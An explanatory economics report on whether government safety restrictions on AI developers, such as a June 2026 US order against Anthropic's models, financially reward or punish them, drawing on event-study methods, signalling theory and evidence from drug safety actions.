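# Do government safety interventions against AI developers reward or punish them financially?

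## The question and how event studies measure it

When a government restricts a product as dangerous, the maker usually loses money because sales stop and customers ask for refunds. AI may be different. Investors value a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) for its power, and a government that restricts one as too dangerous also tells them that it is powerful. A developer that expects to gain financially from a restriction has less reason to avoid it, so policymakers need to know whether this evidence of power outweighs the lost revenue.

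The question became practical on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The administration had relaxed the controls by the start of July (Bove, 2026), but by then commentators had drawn opposite conclusions about the order's financial effect. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, wrote that investors now had to account for a government willing to switch off the company's flagship product overnight, just as Anthropic was preparing its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on an exchange. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Biggest Competitive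 Advantage Just Became a Huge Liability* (2026) argued that breakthroughs across the industry may be worth less than investors assume if crossing a capability threshold triggers a restriction. *Did the Fable 5 Ban Just Become Anthropic's Best IPO Marketing Campaign?*, published by the software company Arbisoft, suggested that the order could serve as advertising, because a ban can signal that a model is capable enough for a government to step in.

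### Kinds of safety intervention

A safety intervention is a government act that limits, suspends or labels a product or firm on the grounds that it is dangerous. This definition excludes taxes and antitrust cases, which may hurt a firm just as much but don't signal danger. Voluntary recalls are a borderline case. Firms often recall a faulty product before a regulator forces them to, and the best-studied samples mix these recalls with compulsory ones.

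What a firm loses depends on the intervention. A suspension removes a product from sale, as when a regulator pulls a drug. The US Food and Drug Administration grades recalls by danger: Class I covers products that could kill or cause serious illness, Class II those that might cause a temporary health problem, and Class III those that break the rules but are unlikely to harm anyone. A delay affects a product that has not yet reached the market, so the firm keeps its present revenue but loses part of its head start. A fine is the easiest intervention to value because the sum is known and the product stays on sale.

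Other interventions bar one group of customers and leave the rest free to buy. Legally, the June order was of this type. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. According to the law firm Steptoe, the order also applied inside the United States because giving a foreign national access there counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic would therefore have needed licences covering all the foreign nationals affected. The bar on one group became a suspension for everybody, so a study that classified the order by its legal form would misjudge its cost.

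A government can also label the firm itself. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier's products from military contracts. According to Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026), the government typically reserves that label for foreign adversaries. President Trump also told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

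### Three meanings of "financially"

An intervention can change a developer's share value, its revenue or its access to capital. Share value is what investors will pay for a claim on the firm's future profits. Revenue is what customers pay now, and AI companies often quote it as run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled to a full year. Access to capital is the firm's ability to raise new money, which depends on timing and terms as well as price.

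An intervention can affect a developer's revenue and its access to capital differently. After the June order, the forecasting company FutureSearch redid its predictions for Anthropic and left most of them unchanged. It still expected annual recurring revenue of about $93 billion in May 2027, an IPO around December 2026 and a valuation near $1.1 trillion. But the late end of its range for the IPO date moved much later, and the low end of its range for the valuation dropped. FutureSearch judged the overall setback small and expected nearly all of it to fall on the company's access to capital and almost none on its revenue, so someone who looked only at sales would have missed it.

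### How an event study works

Economists usually measure effects on share value with an event study. This method estimates how a piece of news changed a firm's value by looking at how its share price moved around that date. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay 1997) gives the usual account of the method, which assumes that investors are rational and act on news quickly. If they do, the price change over a few days reflects their estimate of all the later gains and losses, so researchers don't have to wait years for the firm's accounts.

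Share prices also move with the market, so a raw price change does not isolate the effect of an event. James Dolley's 1933 study of stock splits, perhaps the first event study, counted how many prices rose and how many fell. Later researchers subtracted the movement that would have happened without the event.

The researcher first chooses the event window, the days over which to look for an effect. It normally includes the day of the announcement and the day after, because news released after trading closes can only affect the next day's price. The researcher then chooses an estimation period before the window, often 120 or 250 trading days, to estimate how the share normally behaves. The two periods should not overlap, or the event would distort the benchmark.

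On the estimation period the researcher fits the market model, a straight line through the daily returns:

R = a + b × Rm + e

Here R is the share's return on a given day and Rm is the return of a broad index such as the S&P 500. The constant a is the share's average return when the market does not move, and b is its sensitivity to the market. A share with b = 1.2 tends to fall 1.2% when the market falls 1%. The remainder e is the part of the day's return that the market does not explain, and its standard deviation, s, measures the typical size of that part on an ordinary day.

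The abnormal return (AR) on a day in the event window is the actual return minus the return that the line predicts:

AR = R − (a + b × Rm)

Adding up the abnormal returns over the L days of the window gives the cumulative abnormal return (CAR). To judge whether it is more than chance, the researcher divides it by the share's normal variation over the same number of days:

t = CAR / (s × √L)

If the event had no effect, t would be above +1.96 or below −1.96 only about one time in twenty, and economists usually use those values as the threshold for statistical significance.

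MacKinlay tested the method on a case with a known answer, 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. When earnings beat forecasts, the average abnormal return on the day of the announcement was +0.97%, with a test statistic of 9.28. When earnings fell short, it was −0.68%, with a test statistic of −6.93. When earnings were close to forecast, it was −0.09%, well within the range expected by chance.

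### A worked example

Suppose a regulator suspends a company's product. The company's share has a = 0 and b = 1.2, and its unexplained daily movement has a standard deviation of 2.5%. On the day of the announcement the market falls 1% and the share falls 4.2%. The market model predicts a return of 1.2 × (−1%) = −1.2%, so the abnormal return is −4.2% − (−1.2%) = −3.0%.

The abnormal return of −3.0% cannot be distinguished from noise, because the t-value is only −3.0 / 2.5 = −1.2. A share with this much normal variation makes an unexplained move of 3% or more, up or down, on nearly one trading day in four. Yet for a company worth $100 billion, the fall is a loss of $3 billion, which a newspaper would report as the cost of the suspension. A longer window makes the effect even harder to detect. If the abnormal returns on the next two days were −0.8% and +0.5%, the three-day cumulative abnormal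 return would be −3.3%, but the normal variation over three days is 2.5% × √3, or 4.3%, so t shrinks to about −0.8.

Averaging over many events reduces the noise, because ups and downs unrelated to the interventions cancel out. The standard error of the average falls with the square root of the number of events. For 50 suspensions at 50 such companies, it is 2.5% / √50 = 0.35%.

| Events averaged | Standard error of the average | t-value if the average is −3.0% | Smallest average that passes the test |
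|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50% | −1.2 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.79% | −3.8 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 0.35% | −8.5 | 0.7% |

The same −3.0% that was not meaningful evidence for one company is very strong evidence as the average of 50, assuming the events are independent. If a regulator acted against all 50 companies in the same week, their unexplained movements would probably be related, and the 50 events would provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones.

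The test can miss a real effect, so a result that fails it is not evidence of no effect. MacKinlay calculated that when the true effect is 2% and the standard deviation is 2%, a study of one event detects the effect 17% of the time, and a study of 20 events detects it 99% of the time. With a standard deviation of 4%, which is closer to what a window of several days involves, those figures drop to 8% and 61%. A test of the June order based on a single share price has roughly the same odds of detecting an effect as these one-event studies, unless the true effect was very large.

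Returns around real interventions also vary more than in the example. *Product recalls* (Bernon, Bastl and colleagues, 2018) examined 296 recalls announced between 2005 and 2014 and found an average three-day CAR of −1.87%, with a t-value of −4.21. A few large losses pulled the average down, and the median was only −0.22%. Individual CARs had a standard deviation of 7.6%, far more than ordinary trading would give. When events make prices more volatile, the pre-event estimate of s is too small and the test finds significant effects too often. MacKinlay's remedy is to estimate the variation from the spread of the CARs across events, which again requires many events.

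### Limits of the method

The first difficulty is that investors may already expect the news, and a price responds only to the part of an announcement that surprises them. If a suspension would cut a firm's value by 4% and investors already thought it 75% likely, the price would have fallen by 3% beforehand and would drop only about 1% on the day. In MacKinlay's earnings data, about half of the eventual movement came in the 20 trading days before the announcement. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, argued that anyone betting on AI companies should have seen government intervention coming. To the extent that investors did, the price reaction in June understates what the risk of such orders had cost Anthropic.

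Other news can arrive in the same window. Bernon and colleagues counted only the first announcement of each recall. They dropped recalls that had another recall inside the window or that companies mentioned alongside earnings, because they couldn't tell which news had moved the price. Researchers can filter this way when they have hundreds of events, but not when they have only one. The June order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, after the US stock exchanges had closed. Before they reopened on Monday, dozens of security executives had signed a letter disputing the danger, and Hegseth had publicly welcomed the shutdown.

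An abnormal return is the net of all the event's effects on the firm's value. In studies of recalls, researchers often subtract the direct cost (the sales, repairs, refunds and fines that the intervention takes from the firm) and call the rest reputational loss, which they attribute to lost trust. If the example company's suspension cost it $1 billion directly, the other $2 billion of its $3 billion fall would count as reputational. With AI, the return may also include a gain from capability news, meaning what investors learn about a model's power from a government's decision to restrict it. An abnormal return near zero could then mean that the order did not matter, or that a large loss and a large gain cancelled out. Comparing many events helps here too, because researchers can regress the abnormal returns on features of each case, such as the grade of danger or the length of the suspension,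 and see which of them go with larger falls.

Thin trading makes a price less reliable. For listed shares the harm is usually small. MacKinlay reports that corrections for infrequent trading raise the estimated b of such shares by 10 to 20% but barely change their abnormal returns. The harm can be greater in markets for shares in unlisted companies. A pre-IPO contract is a traded instrument whose price follows the expected value of a company not yet listed on an exchange. Malwa, in *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*, reports that open interest in one such contract on Anthropic, the total value of traders' positions, was $8.6 million in June 2026. Roytburg put the company's valuation at nearly $1 trillion. A few traders can move a market as small as this contract's, and their views may differ from those of the investors who finance the company.

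Private companies, which included Anthropic in June 2026, pose the hardest problem because they have no daily share price. Bernon and colleagues left them out for that reason. Valuations from funding rounds come months apart, and the method detects effects less reliably as the interval between prices grows. In MacKinlay's comparison, a study of 50 firms detects a true effect of 1% in 94% of cases with daily prices, 35% with weekly prices and 12% with monthly prices.

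Researchers can instead study listed companies with a stake in the outcome. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured each listed firm's exposure to AI by how closely its share price moves with worldwide use of AI models. When a leading developer released a new model, shares in the most exposed firms outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. The gap fell to 0.9% after adjusting for other known influences on returns, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. Share prices do seem to respond to news about AI capability, but this gap measures what the news is worth to firms that use or supply AI, and the developer's own gain or loss may be quite different.

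## Why a restriction could raise or lower a developer's value

The net effect of a restriction on a developer's value has seven parts:

change in value = capability news + scarcity + relief − lost sales − compliance cost − reputational loss − cost of further restrictions

The size of each effect depends on the firm and the kind of order. The effects also differ in how they affect rivals and suppliers, so researchers can tell them apart.

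### What a restriction takes from a developer

Lost sales are the profits on purchases customers would have made if the government had not acted. They are large when the product brings in much of the firm's revenue, when the restriction lasts a long time, and when customers who leave do not come back. AI developers sell several models at once, which reduces the loss. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, users could fall back on the older Opus 4.8, as the software developer Parfenov noted in *The Most Powerful Model on the Market Got Pulled by the Government*. Opus 4.8 cost half as much per token (the unit of text by which developers charge), so customers who switched to it still paid Anthropic, but less.

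Whether customers return is harder to predict. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by a Bank of Italy economist, lists reasons for them to stay with their current provider: saved histories, tools they have built into their own systems, and contracts that satisfy their lawyers. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where users can switch models easily, closed models (those whose developers keep the trained parameters private) handled about 80% of traffic in mid-2025, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open ones. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US developers had only 23% of the traffic. The figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that habit delays switching without preventing it permanently.

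Compliance cost is what the firm spends on tests, audits and staff to satisfy the regulator, plus what it loses from slower releases. It is usually smaller than the lost sales from a suspension, but it continues after sales resume. When the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, the company's finance chief warned investors that its new privacy commitments would make product development "more difficult, time-consuming, and costly", according to Fortune (2019).

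To isolate reputational loss, *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) studied 40 penalties that British financial authorities announced between 2001 and 2011. In those years the authorities normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then published the finding and the penalty together, so investors learned everything at once. The average firm lost 1.68% of its value over three days. Fines and compensation explained less than 0.3 percentage points of that, and Armour and colleagues attribute the rest to lost trust.

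The loss depended on who the firm had harmed. In the 26 cases where a firm had wronged its own customers or investors, its value fell by 2.62%. In the 14 cases where the victims were outsiders, for example because the firm had weak controls against money laundering, its value rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24%. People who deal with a firm have much more reason to demand better terms if they might be its next victims than if the harm falls on strangers.

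The danger in a powerful AI model often falls on strangers too, such as the targets of a cyberattack, so customers may lose little trust in the developer if its model is found to be dangerous. But a sudden shutdown harms the customers themselves. If the British pattern holds for AI, the interruption would damage a developer's reputation more than the reason for it.

The last loss, the cost of further restrictions, arises because investors come to expect the government to intervene more often. It is largest when a government does something for the first time, since investors then learn how far it is willing to go. It also affects other firms. Agarwal (2022), in *Law enforcement spillover effects in the financial sector*, found that British enforcement actions lowered the share prices of both the punished firms and comparable ones.

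### Scarcity, barriers and relief

A government that limits how many firms may sell a product, or how much they may sell, lets the remaining sellers charge more. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry with political power could ask for a cash subsidy instead, but that would attract new firms that take a share of it. Control over entry keeps the gain among existing firms. Stigler noted that the US airline regulator had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938, and that the federal deposit insurer's power over new banks had cut the rate of entry by 60%.

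Stigler also looked at regulations that one industry might want imposed on another. In the early 1930s every US state limited truck weights, which officials could justify by the damage heavy trucks do to roads. Limits tended to be looser in states with better roads, but also in states with longer railway hauls, on which trucks competed little with railways. A rule with a genuine safety purpose can therefore also reflect a competitor's interests.

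A ProMarket retrospective, published fifty years after Stigler's article, put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler himself conceded that some regulation plainly hurts the industry it covers. Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed the theory further, makes the milder claim that even rules that improve safety can favour large firms, because the costs weigh more on small ones (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). For example, a testing regime that costs $200 million a year would take 0.4% of the revenue of a developer with $50 billion in annual sales, but half the revenue of one with $400 million.

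A rule's effect on a developer also depends on which firm in the chain of production it applies to. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its model for one use. The developer moves first, both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. Without regulation, the developer invests in safety because a safer product brings it more revenue. If the regulator sets a weak minimum for the specialist alone, the specialist must reach that level whatever the developer does, so the developer can cut its spending and leave the specialist to make up the difference. The final product can end up less safe than it would be without regulation, and the developer is often better off. Well-chosen minimums on both firms can raise the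 profits of both, because each can then rely on the other to invest.

These gains come from general rules that bind many firms. An order against a single company's model takes that company out of the market, and its rivals benefit from the scarcity. The company gains from the scarcity only if it can keep selling to some customers at a higher price, or if the order becomes a rule that its competitors find harder to meet.

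Relief is the gain in a firm's value when a threat ends more mildly than investors feared. Suppose a firm is worth 100 without any penalty, and investors think a fine that costs 10 and a ban that costs 30 are equally likely. They value the firm at 80. If the regulator chooses the fine, the value rises to 90, even though the firm has to pay 10. Facebook's shares rose 1.1% on the day of its $5 billion fine, which was about a month of its revenue.

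Banks show the same pattern on a larger scale. The 25 largest global financial institutions paid more than $285 billion in legal penalties between 2005 and 2015. Flore, Degryse and colleagues (2021), in *Forgive me all my sins*, found that announcements of the penalties raised the institutions' share values and lowered their borrowing costs. The gains may not last. Brož (2024), in *The impact of announcements of regulatory and law enforcement penalties*, studied nearly 600 penalties on banks in the United States and found positive abnormal returns on the day of the announcement, then negative ones some days later. Investors can feel relief only about a threat they already knew of, so an order that arrives without warning brings none, although its later withdrawal can.

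### Restriction as evidence of capability

The effect of capability news on a developer's value depends on what investors already believed, and signalling theory explains how those beliefs change. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes employers who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be. Less productive applicants are worth 1 to an employer and more productive ones are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, and it makes nobody better at the job.

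Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who studies ends up with 2 − y, which is less than 1 if y is above 1. A more productive applicant who studies ends up with 2 − y/2, which is more than 1 if y is below 2. So with any requirement between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants study, and employers are right to believe that education indicates productivity. This works because studying is easier for the more productive applicants. If it were equally hard for everyone, all applicants would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

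Spence used the word "signal" only for attributes that a person can choose to change, and called the others, such as a police record, "indices". A restriction that a developer did not seek is much like a police record. Investors can learn from it, whatever it costs the developer, if governments restrict strong models more often than weak ones. If developers could bring restrictions on themselves by advertising how dangerous their models are, a restriction would become a signal, and it would be informative only if weaker developers found it harder or more expensive to obtain one.

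### Two worked examples

Suppose a developer is worth 100 if its model leads the field and 60 if it does not. Investors think both are equally likely, so they value the developer at 80. The government restricts a leading model with probability 0.4 and a lesser model with probability 0.1.

The chance that the model leads and the government restricts it is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the chance that it is a lesser model and the government restricts it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Restrictions therefore happen 25% of the time, and the model leads in 0.20 / 0.25 = 80% of those cases. After a restriction, the developer is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92 before costs. The capability news is worth 12, so the developer's value rises if the restriction costs it less than 12 in total.

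Now suppose investors were already 90% sure that the model led, and valued the developer at 96. A restriction raises that probability to 0.36 / 0.37, or about 97%, and the developer's value before costs to 98.9. The gain is only about 3, so a fairly small loss of sales would cancel it. The table adds two developers that investors rated less highly.

| Odds of leading, before | Value before | Odds of leading, after | Value after, before costs | Capability news |
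|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0 | 31% | 72.3 | 8.3 |
| 33% | 73.3 | 67% | 86.7 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 80.0 | 80% | 92.0 | 12.0 |
| 90% | 96.0 | 97% | 98.9 | 2.9 |

With these numbers, the gain peaks when investors see a one-in-three chance that the developer is capable, and shrinks towards zero as they become sure either way. News that a developer is capable therefore mainly rewards those whose ability was in doubt. An acknowledged leader gains little from it and probably has more sales to lose.

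Investors also learn something when the government does not act. In the even-odds case, a developer that the government leaves alone has a 40% chance of leading and is worth 76. The 25% chance of being restricted and gaining 12 balances the 75% chance of being left alone and losing 4. Capability news shifts value from the developers that the government leaves alone to those it restricts, but it cannot make developers richer as a group.

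The threshold of 12 assumes that investors had not yet allowed for the cost of a restriction. If they had, the earlier price would have been lower than 80 by a quarter of that cost, because a restriction was 25% likely. The price would then rise on the announcement for any cost below 16. An order that cost the developer 14 would therefore raise the price on the day, even though its cost exceeded the gain from the capability news. Financial economists have modelled such cases since *Partially anticipated events* (Malatesta and Thompson, 1985). A positive abnormal return therefore does not prove that the gain from a restriction exceeded its cost.

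### Where the assumptions may fail

Investors can see much of a model's capability for themselves, though the example assumes they can't. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, a widely used index of benchmarks already ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers can also try a model on their own work within hours. If such evidence moves the odds from 50% to 90% before the government acts, the value of the capability news falls from 12 to about 3. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) extends Spence's model to buyers like these, who have direct but imperfect information about quality.

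Public tests cover dangerous skills less fully, and a government may know things about those skills that investors do not. But some official results are also public. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published results on expert-level cyberattack tasks. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a second developer's model scored 71.4% on them, against 68.6% for Anthropic's then-current Mythos model. If a government restricted one of the two models, an investor who had read those results would not conclude from the restriction that its developer was the sole leader.

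The example also assumes that governments restrict models because they are capable. If politics plays a large part, a restriction is much weaker evidence of capability. If the probability of restriction stays at 0.4 for a leading model but rises from 0.1 to 0.3 for a lesser one, the gain from the capability news falls from 12 to about 3 at even prior odds. If the two probabilities are equal, the gain is zero. The news can also lower the developer's value. For example, the government might mainly act against weak safeguards, and lesser developers might have weaker ones, so that it restricts 10% of leading models and 20% of the others. A restriction then lowers the probability that the developer leads from 50% to 33%, and the developer loses 6.7 before any costs.

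The June 2026 order shows how hard it can be to tell which assumption applies. Parfenov, like Arbisoft, thought it was good marketing for Anthropic. But the official reason for the order was a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards, and Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a jailbreak. If Anthropic is right, the order was evidence of one narrow weakness and gave investors no reason to think better of the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes a case study in which a model found none of nine software bugs alone and all nine with assistance. A demonstration of danger may therefore depend as much on the people and tools around a model as on the model itself.

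Even if a restriction reveals a leading model, leading may be worth less afterwards. In the even-odds case, suppose investors conclude that governments will keep restricting whichever model leads, and so value a leader at 85 instead of 100. After the restriction the developer is worth 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 80, the same as before, and lost sales reduce that further. This is probably the most damaging objection for a frontier developer, since the order that raises its odds of leading also makes leading less valuable.

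Finally, investors may read the same order as a sign that the firm is hard to trust. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) uses signalling theory to argue that AI companies cannot choose which of their visible actions others will treat as signals. One action can also mean different things to customers, competitors and regulators. Suppose an untrustworthy developer is worth 20 less than a trustworthy one, and a restriction raises investors' estimate of the probability that the developer is untrustworthy from 10% to 40%. The developer's value then falls by 6, half the effect of the capability news in the first example.

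### What each part predicts

Each part predicts a different pattern of gains and losses:

| Part | The restricted developer | Its rivals | Its suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | Falls, most after long bans on main products | Rise as customers switch | Flat if customers switch, down if they stop buying |
| Compliance cost | Small, lasting fall | Fall if the rule covers them, small firms most | Little change |
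| Reputational loss | Falls by more than the direct cost | Rise, unless distrust spreads to them | Little change |
| Further restrictions | Falls | Fall, the most similar ones most | Fall |
| Capability news | Rises, most where investors had doubts | Fall | Flat or up |
| Scarcity and barriers | Rises only if it can still sell | Established ones rise, newcomers fall | Fall if total sales shrink |
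| Relief | Rises, after an earlier fall | Rise if they faced the same threat | Rise slightly |

The column on rivals is the most useful for telling these explanations apart. Capability news and relief both raise the restricted developer's value, but capability news should lower its rivals' value, while relief should leave it unchanged or raise it. Relief also requires an earlier fall in the developer's value. Lost sales and fear of further restrictions both lower the developer's value, but lost sales should raise its rivals' value, while fear of further restrictions should lower it.

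When a firm files for bankruptcy, its competitors can lose or gain value. Lang and Stulz (1992) found in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* that competitors lose 1% of their value on average, and more in industries where share prices usually move together. In concentrated industries with little debt, however, competitors gained about 2.2%, according to EventStudyTools' *Competitive Dynamics*, because investors expected them to take over the failing firm's business. Only a few companies build frontier models, which suggests that a restriction on one would benefit its rivals, but they also build similar products under the same governments, which suggests that the rivals would lose value too.

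Capability news alone can change rivals' market value substantially. Taboga compared the market's reaction to Kimi K3 with its reaction to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. DeepSeek R1 seemed to show that developers could train strong models cheaply, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17.0% in the days when the market reacted. Kimi K3 came with no such claim. The largest losses Taboga reports after its release were at two other Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (35.1%) and MiniMax (17.1%), while pre-IPO contracts on Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 1.8% and 5.0%. Other news affected both periods, including company earnings and, in 2026, a fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so Taboga does not treat the falls as effects of the releases alone. But the comparison suggests that if a restriction reveals a strong model, competitors at the same level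 should lose most, and chip suppliers should lose little unless investors also learn that the model was cheap to build.

Customers and other software firms can gain or lose too. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) treats public evidence of AI capability as a shock that investors should price differently from firm to firm. For example, evidence that AI can modernise old software threatens companies that sell this work by the hour and helps companies that need it done.

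Evidence from suppliers is the least clear because several also own shares in developers. Amazon and Alphabet sell computing power and have invested in Anthropic, and Amazon also has a stake in OpenAI. If a restriction sent Anthropic's customers to OpenAI, Amazon would lose on one holding and gain on the other, and both would be small compared with the rest of its business.

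## Evidence from drug safety actions

Governments have long acted against drugs that are both valuable and dangerous. Most large drug makers are listed companies and each safety action has a date, so economists can run event studies of these actions. If restrictions mainly cost the maker money, share prices should fall after a warning. If a warning also persuades investors that a drug is powerful, at least some prices should rise.

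### From advisory to withdrawal

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug after three phases of human trials, but some side effects appear only once many more people take it. Doctors and patients report suspected harms, and the agency's staff review them. Few reviews lead to public action. *Find and Replace* (Krieger, Li and Thakor, 2021) reports that the FDA's surveillance office supported 7,446 safety reviews in 2017, of which 11 ended in a public advisory.

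An advisory describes the risk, summarises the evidence and recommends what doctors and patients should do. The agency called these notices Public Health Advisories until 2010 and has called them Drug Safety Communications since. An advisory does not take a drug off sale, but it often announces a stronger step.

A label change alters the official text that comes with the drug. New entries, from mildest to most serious, are precautions, adverse reactions, warnings and boxed warnings. The boxed warning, which the FDA introduced in 1979, has a thick black border and covers risks of death or serious injury. According to *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings*, a label needs a new warning as soon as plausible evidence links the drug to a significant risk, even if nobody has shown that the drug causes the harm.

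A drug with a boxed warning stays on sale because doctors can manage the risk. *US postmarketed drug removals* explains that a drug is withdrawn for safety when doctors cannot manage the risk well enough for the approved use. Companies also stop selling drugs for business reasons. According to RAPS's *Is a Drug Unsafe or Just Unprofitable*, 118 of the drugs that the FDA approved between 1980 and 2009 later left the US market, only 26 of them explicitly for safety reasons. A study that counted every one of these exits as a safety action would therefore mostly cover commercial decisions.

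The FDA approved the heartburn drug Propulsid in 1993. It later issued several strong warnings and had the label changed to caution patients with certain conditions against taking the drug, but some of them still took it. According to California Healthline's *PROPULSID*, the drug's maker, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, agreed with the FDA to stop marketing it after reports linked it to 80 deaths.

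### What a warning costs the maker

Higgins, Yan and Chatterjee (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Adverse Regulatory Events*, measured how label changes affect drug sales. They studied drugs sold in both the United States and the United Kingdom between 2003 and 2009 that the FDA relabelled while the British label stayed the same for at least two years, and used each drug's British sales as the benchmark. They also measured sales across the drug's immediate market (for an HIV drug, other drugs that work the same way) and its wider market (other antivirals).

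| First label change | Sales of the drug | Sales in its immediate market | Sales in its wider market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | −16.9% | −5.1% | −4.7% |
| Precaution or adverse reaction | −14.7% | −5.1% | −4.0% |
| Warning or boxed warning | −36.3% | −10.0% | −8.3% |

Sales fell most after the most serious warnings, but even a mild precaution reduced them noticeably. Few doctors routinely read labels, so Higgins and colleagues suggest that rival companies' sales representatives spread much of the news about warnings. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* found that use of the drug also declined after a boxed warning about psychiatric side effects, even though causal evidence for those effects is lacking.

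Higgins and colleagues also ran an event study on the makers' shares. The cumulative abnormal return averaged −0.49% from the day before the announcement to the day after, and −0.76% when the window began three days before. Both results were significant at the 1% level. They correspond to average losses of $569 million and $882 million in market value, which implies that the average maker was worth about $116 billion.

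An estimated $186 million of this loss came from the drug itself. That is a fall of about 1.2 million pills or equivalent doses a month, multiplied by the median wholesale price of $2.36 and by 66 months, the average patent life remaining. The maker's market value therefore fell by three to five times the sales that the drug would lose.

Higgins and colleagues attribute the remaining $383 million to $696 million to lower future innovation. But that figure comes from subtracting one rough estimate from another, so it also includes expected lawsuits, lost trust in the maker's other drugs and any error in the $186 million. The calculation shows that investors expected costs beyond the drug's sales, but not what those costs were.

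Advisories seem to have larger effects than relabelling. Conti, Huskamp and Berndt (2011), in *The Effect of FDA Advisories on Branded Pharmaceutical Firms' Valuations*, studied nine patented drugs that received advisories between 2005 and 2008. The makers' shares fell by 3.1% within three days and by 11% within five. The difference may be partly because advisories attract heavy press coverage, while many label changes are minor.

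The average five-day loss of 11% for all nine makers is doubtful. For the six drugs with the strongest market positions, Conti and colleagues found falls of 2.4% within three days and 3.1% within five. If those six makers lost about 3%, the other three must have lost roughly 27% on average. Those three, GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis and Aventis, were among the world's largest drug companies, and a loss of that size in a week would have been extraordinary. The three-day results are more consistent with each other and deserve more weight.

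Drug makers also earn less after safety advisories. Krieger and colleagues followed 607 listed drug developers from 2000 to 2016, 54 of which received a total of 175 advisories. In the three years after an advisory, a firm's annual earnings were lower than those of comparable firms by 17.8% of its total assets. The effect is very large partly because half of the affected firms had assets below $400 million, and one drug matters a great deal to a company of that size. Affected firms were also 7.7 percentage points more likely to withdraw a product in a given year, compared with a usual rate of 1.4%.

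Krieger and colleagues found that the ratio of the firms' market value to the book value of their assets also fell in the year of the advisory, but the fall over the whole three years was not statistically significant. The firms had responded by buying drugs that other companies were already testing, usually for the same diseases, and these new projects made up for part of the loss.

### Withdrawals and the Vioxx case

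Shareholders often lose money long before a drug leaves the market. Ahmed, Gardella and Nanda (2002), in *Wealth Effect of Drug Withdrawals on Firms and Their Competitors*, found significant shareholder losses when reports of adverse reactions appeared and again when the firm withdrew the drug. An event study that covers only the withdrawal therefore understates the total loss. Smaller firms lost a larger share of their value, and firms lost more when they abandoned a drug late in clinical trials than when they withdrew one already on sale.

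In 2000, Bristol Myers Squibb lost 23% of its value, or $30 billion, when it withdrew Vanlev in the last stage of trials, according to *The Financial and Market Impact of Catastrophic Product Failure* (Zhang, 2006). Johnson & Johnson lost 11%, or about $10 billion, the same year over Propulsid, which was already on sale. A likely reason for the difference is that a new drug has yet to earn any of the income investors paid for, while an older drug has already earned part of it.

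Ahmed and colleagues also found smaller losses when many firms withdrew the same type of drug. One possible explanation is that when every version of a drug causes the same harm, the fault probably lies in the chemistry, so customers have no reason to trust one maker less than another. Another is that investors expect further withdrawals after the first, so the later announcements contain less news.

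Whether the FDA or the firm decides on a recall may also matter. *Product Regulation and Stock Prices* (Hingorani, Shastri and Shastri, 1994) found that share prices fell when the FDA mandated a recall but did not change when the firm recalled a product voluntarily. This does not prove that the FDA's order caused the fall, since firms may volunteer mainly when the problem is small. Firms also differ in how long they wait, and *Short-termism, Bad News Disclosure, and Public Health* (Kim, 2023) found that those under more short-term pressure from investors recall drugs later.

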